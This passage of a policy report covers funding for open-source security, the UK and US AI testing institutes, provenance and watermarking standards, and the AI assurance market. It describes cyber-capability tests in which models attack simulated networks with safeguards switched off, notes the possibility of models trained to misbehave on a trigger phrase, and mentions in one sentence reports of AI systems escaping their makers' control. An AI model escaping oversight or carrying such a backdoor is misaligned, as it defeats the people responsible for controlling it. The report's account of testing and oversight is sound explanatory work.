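| New bug reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
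| Closed bug reports and requests | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| New releases | −48% | 0.06 |

The funding clearly produced more work, as expected when contracts pay people to write code. It did not bring in more contributors, so the projects still depended on much the same people. Domenech Burin finds no significant effect on closed reports, but the estimate is large and uncertain, so the funding may have helped there too. The fall in releases is harder to explain, but it may not be real because her model fitted that measure poorly.

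The study covers only four of the agency's 187 projects, and the ranges around its estimates are wide. It also does not measure whether the software became more secure, a main reason for the funding. Projects that nearly won funding would have been a better comparison group, but Domenech Burin could not use them because they had not agreed to take part in research.

The German model is now spreading. GitHub, the code-hosting company, funded an OpenForum Europe study of how a similar EU fund could work. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* asked for at least €350 million from the next EU budget and a common fund that companies and national governments could also pay into. In June 2026 the European Commission announced an open source strategy worth €2 billion over seven years, which includes a maintenance fund. *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), by the free software campaign group FSFE,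 compares this with the €264 billion that Europe spends each year on proprietary software and services. The strategy's yearly amount is about 0.1% of that. The German agency is already running a pilot for an EU fund, and until 30 November it asked developers which projects matter most.

### Who paid afterwards

| Who paid | Tools | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger project | SELinux | Part of Linux and Android | Needs a host that wants the code |
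| Members | Suricata, seL4 | Both still active | Work follows members' needs, and members can leave |
| One agency | CVE, tools that rely on OTF | Funding crises in 2025, then recovery | One official or missed deadline can stop the money |
| Almost nobody | OpenSSL until 2014 | A severe flaw, then rescue by companies | Problems stay hidden until something breaks |

The identity steering group, which dissolved when its NIST grants ended, also belongs in the last row. Let's Encrypt is closest to the member-funded tools, since corporate sponsors have paid most of its costs.

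SELinux looks the safest of these tools, but its funding may be a result of its success as much as a cause. Red Hat and Google supported it because it solved a problem in products they were already selling. A tool with no such customers could copy SELinux's arrangements exactly and still find no one to maintain it. Member funding has the same limit, so it suits Suricata, which companies can build into products they sell, better than CVE, which has to stay free to everyone to be useful. For a shared list like CVE, public money from several governments would probably be safer than a membership scheme or a single contract.

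These examples also have survivorship bias. People write histories of tools that lasted, while a tool that failed may leave only an award notice and an abandoned website. Few people remember the research systems the NSA tried in the 1990s before SELinux. The cases here show how tools survived but not how often. The German agency's evaluation has a milder form of this bias, because the agency picks projects that many others already depend on. A better test would take every award that one program made in one year and find out what happened to each.

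## Government AI testing bodies and their grants, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government team that would test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Neither team can force a company to hand over a model or change one, so both depend on voluntary agreements. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing the British institute's findings about their models. The American institute had a small budget and little influence over its government's decisions about AI, and by November it had no permanent director.

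### Two institutes

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

The American testing body is part of NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave it a mandate centered on national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI.

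| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | DSIT | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of the British total |
| Head | Interim director Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Acting director Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST |

The American budget depends on whether one counts a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the federal technology fund that had supported Login.gov. Counting half of the loan brings the total to about $15 million, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),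 an Associated Press story, leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

Developers let the British institute test their leading models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the American center since the Biden administration, and the center later made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The companies get free expert testing and probably some protection against calls for regulation. But they can decline to cooperate, so both bodies depend on their goodwill.

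### Tools and tests

The British institute's best-known tool is Inspect, free software for testing AI models. A test in Inspect has three main parts:

1. A dataset contains the tasks, often with the right answers.
2. A solver runs the model on each task, and may let it use tools such as a command line.
3. A scorer marks the results.

UK AISI publishes Inspect as open-source software so that others can use and build on it. Researchers who share a test written in Inspect can run it on new models and check each other's work. UK AISI gives no figures for how many people use Inspect, and it may not know who does, because users of open-source software don't have to register.

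The two institutes also share tests. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results before Moonshot was due to release the model for anyone to download. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
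- The Last Ones is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a way to enter. Kimi K3's result therefore shows that it can attack small, badly protected networks on its own once someone has given it access. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

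On 27 July NIST announced a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. It will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The data have to stay private because a model that has seen a test's questions during training can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing systems, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. The two had signed a research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%.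 Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Contrary to what Scale's researchers had expected, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Scale also kept the DualChem data private, which protects the test from the models but makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. NIST could publish every detail of AES and invite attacks because a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, but an AI test can lose its value once it is published. Outsiders therefore have to trust whoever writes and runs the private tests, including, in this case, a company that hopes to build more of them for the government.

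CAISI also writes guidance for other testers. It took comments until March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmarks. A newer draft, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST also lists an agreement with GSA, the agency that runs Login.gov, to support testing when the government buys AI.

### Who acts on the results

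FIPS 140 certificates matter to vendors because federal agencies must buy certified encryption. No agency has to reject an AI model that does badly on a CAISSI test, and CAISSI does not issue certificates or set a pass mark. Its agreement with GSA could eventually give the results some weight in purchasing, but so far mainly developers rely on them.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. This is fairly good evidence that the British tests help developers before a release. It is weaker evidence that the American tests do not, since companies choose what to publish and may have received American findings in private.

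Ministers and regulators also use the British institute's work. Transformer reports that this work informs regulation and that the institute collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

CAISI had much less influence over the biggest American decision about AI models in 2026, when its parent agency, the Commerce Department, restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable with export controls. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the government's decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

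Members of Congress use CAISI's reports. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted the Kimi K3 findings in a letter asking Lutnick how the department would prevent similar Chinese models from causing security incidents.

### British grants

The British institute also pays outside researchers. Its largest program, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

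| Program | Total | Awards | Size of each award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | About £4 million | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | – | Up to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |

The figures for the first two programs come from *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) and *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* (Government Technology).

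The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board chose the winners. The American trusted identities program also started with short applications, but it funded a smaller share of them in its first round.

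Winners can also get computing time and regular advice from one of the institute's researchers. One winner, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language that people can follow. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems.

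Some of the fund's money comes from the companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. The grants pay for research, not for tests of these companies' models, and outside reviewers limit any funder's influence on who receives them. But a company that can withdraw both its donation and its cooperation with testing has some leverage over the institute.

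In February 2026, UK AISI said that a second round of Alignment Project grants would open that summer. Its page *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program as "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. This may be because the first round used the whole £27 million, so a second would have needed new donors or more public money. Grant winners therefore have no obvious successor program to apply to, even though the institute received 13 times as many applications as it funded.

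### The American center in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he held the post for only four days. A department official thanked him and said it had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Chris Fall became director.

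In May the department deleted a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and security that set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before wider release. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The NSA has more expertise in attacks than CAISI, but it is also behind Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with a possible back door.

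A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction followed concerns that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House said only that many agencies were contributing to its AI policy. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

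Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should deal with serious security risks, but argued that public findings help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

CAISI still published some results during the halt: a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, and the Kimi K3 results on 23 July. Both models are Chinese, so the restriction may have applied mainly to American ones. Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan had asked for such evaluations.

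Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason and promised a new director within weeks. Khanna's letter says the White House removed both Burns and Fall, but there is less evidence that it removed Fall.

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The White House then created a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the pact with six developers. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. Its plans might include an industry-run safety body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

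By 8 November, officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. CAISSI still had no permanent director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

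A close relationship with the head of government can help a testing body, as Leung's two jobs in Britain suggest. But the British institute publishes results, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if it becomes less critical. Political interference is much harder to detect when a testing body has an informal reporting line and publishes fewer reports.

### More money and a legal basis

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that it would cost CAISI $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asked of it, while a limited version that ran basic tests would cost $26 million. IFP based its estimates on the staff needed for each task, at about $350,000 per person per year including overheads.

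| Part of the $84 million | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Managers, support staff, contracts, computing and other overhead | About $32 million |

The first four rows would pay for about 150 people, which seems reasonable for a body doing similar work to the British institute's, but IFP used British staffing as a guide, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation. IFP also assumed that tests could run for many years before needing major updates, which looks too optimistic. By July 2026, Kimi K3 and four publicly released American models had completed The Last Ones, and the best of the American models succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A test that most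 new models pass can no longer show which of them is more dangerous, so the institutes will need money to keep replacing their tests.

A draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad AI bill, would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, but it would also have overridden state AI laws in a way that most Democrats opposed. According to Transformer, this had all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress. The president requested $27 million in his fiscal 2027 budget, close to IFP's estimate for a limited center.

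The most advanced proposal is a narrower House bill, H.R. 9363, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million.

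An authorisation provides no money until Congress appropriates it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The bill had not moved beyond the committee by then, and in November CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year. IFP notes that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account, so the administration could have given the center more without a new law.

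A law would make it harder for a later administration to close the center, and the bill also orders a study of whether the center should leave NIST. But Transformer notes that more money and permanent status would not oblige anyone to listen to it. The draft Great American AI Act went further by having the center license private auditors, which would have given companies a legal reason to deal with it.

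### If the money stopped

CAISSI depends on one government's yearly budget, much as the CVE list depends on one contract. The British institute has far more money and describes its funding as long-term, but it also relies mostly on a single department. If either body closed, some of its work would last much longer than the rest.

Inspect could survive because its code is public, but someone would have to maintain it, as OpenSSL's users discovered. Testers could keep using the written guidance for years, as federal agencies still use the identity guidelines that NIST revised during the trusted identities program. Private test questions would become less useful without staff to protect and replace them.

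Access to unreleased models would be the hardest thing to replace. Developers trust particular teams with their models before release, and a new body would have to earn that trust. Developers could hire private testers in the meantime, but those testers would have the same incentive problem as the Common Criteria laboratories.

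## Records of origin for software, models and media, 2018 to 2026

A laboratory's test of an AI model is useful to a customer only if she is running the model the laboratory tested. A signed record of origin can show that she is. Engineers developed these records for ordinary software, partly with American research grants, and AI developers have begun to use them for models. A group of large companies wrote the main standard for such records in photographs and video. Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required AI companies to mark the images, video and audio that their systems produce.

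### How a signed record works

1. The maker's software calculates a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. It writes a statement that contains the hash and describes how the file came about, such as the tool, the time and any edits.
3. It signs the statement with a private key and attaches a certificate that links the matching public key to a name.
4. The recipient's software hashes the file again and compares the two results. It then checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

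*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) compares several methods and warns that valid provenance does not prove that content is true. The signer may be lying, or someone may have stolen the signing key. A camera that records provenance will also produce a valid record when it photographs a fake picture on a screen.

### Software

A signature on a finished program does not show how the developer built it. In 2019 attackers broke into SolarWinds, whose network software many US agencies used, and in 2020 they inserted malicious code into an update while the company's computers were building it. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

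By then, *In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) had described a method that addresses this weakness. A project's owner signs a plan that lists each step, such as writing, testing and building, and who may carry it out. Each person or computer then signs a record of the files that went into its step and the files that came out. The customer's software checks that the output of one step matches the input of the next, so a file that no developer submitted will cause the check to fail. A hacked build server could still sign a false record of its inputs, and detecting this requires a second server that builds the same program independently.

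The team that invented in-toto recreated about 30 real attacks, and NYU Tandon's *New, free tool adds layer of security for the software supply chain* reports that in-toto would have prevented at least 83% of them. This is probably close to an upper limit, since ordinary users would make more mistakes than the inventors.

The public cost of in-toto was low. The project's own description lists about $1 million from DARPA and about $2 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF). One NSF grant paid specifically for getting the tool into widespread use (Cappos, Curtmola et al., *in-toto*). In 2019 the project joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a branch of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and CNCF gave it "graduated" status in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025).

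Some of the same researchers had earlier worked on The Update Framework, which protects software updates even if an attacker steals some of the signing keys. It divides signing among several keys, can require more than one signature, and gives records expiry dates so that an attacker cannot pass off an old, flawed version as the latest. The National Science Foundation supported this project too, and the Department of Homeland Security paid for a version for cars.

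A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. It lets a company check whether its software contains a component found to have a flaw, but it does not prevent attacks. In 2018 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, began bringing together software makers, hospitals, device manufacturers and others to agree on what the list should contain. NTIA organized the meetings, and participants did much of the work. After the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered NIST in May 2021 to write guidance for federal suppliers that covered SBOMs. NTIA published a list of the minimum contents of an SBOM that July.

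The purchasing rule that followed was weaker than the order suggested. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose makers declared that they followed NIST's secure development practices, but let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM. In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to send evidence for their declarations to CISA, but President Trump cancelled that requirement in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the 2022 rule as well. Agencies may still ask for declarations and SBOMs, but neither is required.

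American regulators also require SBOMs for new medical devices that connect to the internet, and an EU law will require them for most products with digital parts from December 2027. A buyer still has to compare an SBOM with known flaws, usually through the CVE list, so a fragile CVE program makes SBOMs less useful too.

### AI models

An AI model is usually a folder of large files. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, released the first stable version of a model-signing tool that engineers from Google and NVIDIA helped write. The tool hashes every file in the folder and signs the list of hashes, so a change to any file makes verification fail.

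The tool puts that list in in-toto's statement format. It can sign through Sigstore, a free service that Google, Red Hat and Purdue University helped to start. The developer logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate that lasts a few minutes, so there is no long-term key to steal. Sigstore records the signature in a public log and uses The Update Framework to distribute its own public keys. In-toto and The Update Framework, which American research agencies funded for ordinary software, have therefore become part of how companies sign AI models.

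A valid signature shows that a downloaded model is the one its developer released, but not what data the developer used or whether someone trained the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. A customer who adapts the model creates new files, which need their own record. Signing is also voluntary, so a company that wants to check every model it downloads will find many unsigned.

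### Photographs, video and audio

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, writes the main standard for media. Its records, called Content Credentials, work much like the signed records above. When someone edits a photograph, the editing program adds a new record that refers to the old one, so a viewer can follow the history. Member companies do most of the work. Governments have mainly given advice and tried the records themselves. In January 2025 the US Department of Defense issued guidance telling organisations to start preparing (Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*), and in October 2026 the British government announced a trial on some of its own content (Government Communications' *Content Credentials*).

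The record is normally stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive data kept with the picture, so a screenshot does not include it. An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it is in the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that a detector can find. For text, it uses a secret key to make the model slightly more likely to choose some words over others that would fit equally well. A detector with the key then checks whether those words appear more often than chance would explain. This check needs a fairly long text.

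*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that SynthID's image watermark survives common edits more than 99% of the time, but concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who can examine how the system works.

A watermark can also carry a pointer to a stored copy of a lost C2PA record. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 12 openly available watermarking methods for this purpose. PixelSeal gave the best balance for images and video, and AudioSeal for sound. The detectors for all versions of another method, TrustMark, found a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none, so the researchers advise checking for the specific message the watermark should contain.

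The same study tested 35 fingerprinting methods, which recognise a picture by comparing it with a registry of known pictures. Fingerprinting doesn't require changing the picture, but someone has to run the registry.

DARPA funded a different approach, tools that look for signs of manipulation and need neither a record of a file's origin nor cooperation from whoever made it. Its Media Forensics program began in 2016, and its successor, Semantic Forensics, looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. Semantic Forensics published a catalog of its open-source tools. In 2025 DARPA and a research institute linked to UL, the safety-mark organisation, agreed to continue the work. The tools give only a probability that a file was manipulated, and better generators make fewer of the errors they look for.

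| Technology | Who paid for the early work | Who runs it now |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto, The Update Framework | Mainly US research agencies | Linux Foundation projects |
| SBOMs | NTIA, which ran the meetings, and participants | Several standards groups, with guidance from CISA |
| Model signing | Companies, building on publicly funded software | A Linux Foundation project |
| C2PA | Member companies | Its steering committee, hosted by the Linux Foundation |
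| SynthID | Google | Google |
| Detection tools | DARPA | Their developers, with testing linked to UL |

### Whether platforms keep and show the records

Most people see pictures on social media, so the records help them only if the platforms keep and display those records. In 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms. All eight removed the marker, and only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description, according to a copy of the story in the AI Incident Database.

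Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The percentages below come from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, and the explanations from IPTC (2026), a standards body for news organisations whose own metadata field is another way to mark AI content.

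| Platform | Share labelled | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read C2PA records but not IPTC's field, so it missed Meta's content |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read both, but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled all of OpenAI's content but missed some of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed some of Meta's content |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Seemed to read IPTC's field but not C2PA records |

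LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised content from two of the three companies, so both scored 67%. Better coordination between companies would have fixed much of this without new technology. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, but it did not seem to add C2PA records to images and videos from its own AI site.

Four of the five platforms improved between the two tests, though the samples were small. These were also easy cases, because the generators' makers had promised to mark what the generators produced. Someone who wants to deceive people can use a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting.

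### What a platform gains

The platform is the relying party, and it has less reason to use these records than shops had to accept ID.me, which brought them customers. A label does not obviously bring a platform new users or revenue, and it upsets some of the people who post. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on real photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed the label to "AI info". YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports similar complaints about several platforms. Removing metadata also has benefits, because it makes files smaller and can hide where someone took a picture.

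Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the leaders of C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. This suggests that reading the records is feasible and that showing them to users is a lower priority. Platforms also promised labels partly in response to pressure from regulators, and the promise alone may have relieved some of that pressure.

Browsers could push websites towards HTTPS by marking those without it as insecure. Platforms cannot yet do the same with photographs that lack a record of origin, because almost all genuine photographs lack one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter people from removing records, a checker would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, and that this would work only if genuine content carried records too. Labelling only some AI content may also lead viewers to trust unlabelled fakes.

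### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and offer a way to detect the marks. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's AI Transparency Act has similar rules for providers and adds duties for platforms.

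| Date | Where | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers must mark the output of new AI systems, and businesses must label deepfakes they publish |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers with over a million monthly users must add hidden records and offer a free detection tool |
| 30 September 2026 | California | The provider rules extend to companies of any size |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking rule extends to systems already on the market before August |
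| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must detect and display records and must not knowingly remove them |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required records |
| 2028 | California | New cameras and similar devices start adding records |

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the September change, which also ended a duty to offer users a visible label. Californians will therefore depend more on platforms to show them the hidden records. Mayer Brown (2025) explains the rule for sites that host models, and Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives the date for cameras.

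The EU rules do not require a platform to display marks simply because it hosts other people's posts. The EU has published a code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to comply. Its section on marking has 95 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). According to IPTC (2026), signatories agree to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, to provide a free detector, and to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. At present, a fact-checker has to upload a picture to each company's system in turn.

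Early compliance was poor. That August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large AI providers. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator. The EU's transition period for older systems had not yet ended, so some of the seven may have added a detector since.

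California's platform rules will test whether a legal duty can do what voluntary promises did not, but they contain some large exceptions. Platforms must avoid removing records only "to the extent technically feasible". They can also ignore records that do not follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

### Who decides which signers count

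These laws do not name C2PA, so a rival standard could qualify. But IPTC says C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the EU code's description of signed metadata. A standard that companies wrote for themselves is therefore becoming the normal way to obey the law.

C2PA also keeps a list of certificate issuers that its checkers trust, and a product must pass the coalition's conformance program to get a certificate from one of them. A photographer or small software maker can sign a file without such a certificate, but a checker that uses the C2PA list will not recognise the signer. Companies that make AI generators or run social platforms, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and now TikTok, help govern the coalition. They could raise the cost of joining or choose rules that make their own duties easier, and a small newsroom would have little power to stop them.

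The coalition presents itself as an open body. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes it as a "non-profit, multi-stakeholder standards body" that the Linux Foundation hosts, and argues that a common standard is better than separate labels from each vendor. An earlier white paper, C2PA (2025), says adoption is meant to be opt-in and to respect privacy and human rights. The C2PA specification also lets checkers use other lists of trusted signers, and IPTC already keeps one for news publishers.

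These are real safeguards, because anyone can read the specification and publishers have their own list. But being opt-in protects people less once a law requires records, and an extra list helps a publisher only if the big platforms use it. So far, though, the platform tests suggest that the coalition has too little influence over its members, since Meta could help govern the standard without fully using it. The risk of capture will grow if the laws work, because being left off the list will then harm a signer much more.

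*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, and it includes mathematical checks of the core protocols. It concludes that the specifications do not meet their claimed security goals and should not yet be relied on for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Companies are now building products around the standard to meet legal deadlines, and changing it will become more expensive as more cameras and platforms adopt it.

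## The market for independent AI checks, 2021 to 2026

A customer who has checked where a model came from must still decide whether it is safe to use, by testing it, trusting the developer, or relying on an independent check. The British government has been trying to build a market for such checks since December 2021, when its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a first plan for AI assurance. In 2026 several American states passed laws on who may check AI systems, but only Illinois will require the largest developers to pay for an annual audit.

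### The British roadmap

In September 2025 the UK government published a second plan, on third-party firms that check other companies' AI systems. According to the plan, more than 524 companies work in British AI assurance. They employ about 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of about 24 people and just under £2 million per company.

These figures are a poor measure of the market for independent checks because the government's definition of assurance includes companies' checks on their own systems, and the roadmap says third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. It cites a November 2024 analysis that found 161 assurance firms based in Britain, less than a third of the larger figure, without explaining the difference. Its forecast of £18.8 billion for 2035 would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years and depends on removing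 the barriers to wider use of AI.

The government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance:

- Certify or register the individuals who do the work.
- Certify particular processes, such as a method for finding bias in an AI system.
- Accredit whole firms as competent.

It chose to start with individuals. A consortium of professional and standards bodies will spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics and setting out the skills assurers need and the information they need from the companies they check. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

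The government thought the market was too young for the other two options, certifying processes and accrediting firms. AI standards are still new, so certifying a process could wrongly suggest that experts agree on it and discourage firms from changing it as methods improve. Firms also offer such varied services that one set of accreditation requirements for all of them would be hard to write. The accreditation service UKAS is running a narrower pilot for bodies that certify how companies manage AI.

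The roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria as evidence that certification can be slow and costly. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. This is reasonable evidence about cost, but the Common Criteria mainly certify products, and the roadmap's plans exclude AI products. The shortage of trained evaluators that slowed the American testing programs is a better argument for starting with people.

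Britain has a similar shortage. Research done for the government with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, found that assurance firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and not practical enough. But certifying individual auditors does not remove a firm's reason to be lenient with its clients.

Assurers also struggle to get information. Companies worry about exposing trade secrets, and some do not keep the records an assurer would need. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tested secure enclaves, protected computing environments that let an outsider evaluate an AI system without full access to it. The roadmap promises to identify the information assurers need and look for ways to encourage companies to provide it, but it gives assurers no right to that information.

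### The £11 million fund

The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of checking highly capable AI systems, with a first round due to open in spring 2026. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the fund will pay for research, pilot projects and prototypes in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy.

Little of that money may be left for open competition. The government announced £10.5 million, as part of the fund, for a new AI measurement center at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. If all of that comes out of the original £11 million, other applicants will share £500,000. An earlier competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, gave slightly more than £500,000 to four teams working on bias. The OECD's entry on the fund, updated in late July 2026, still describes it as £11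 million and lists no winners.

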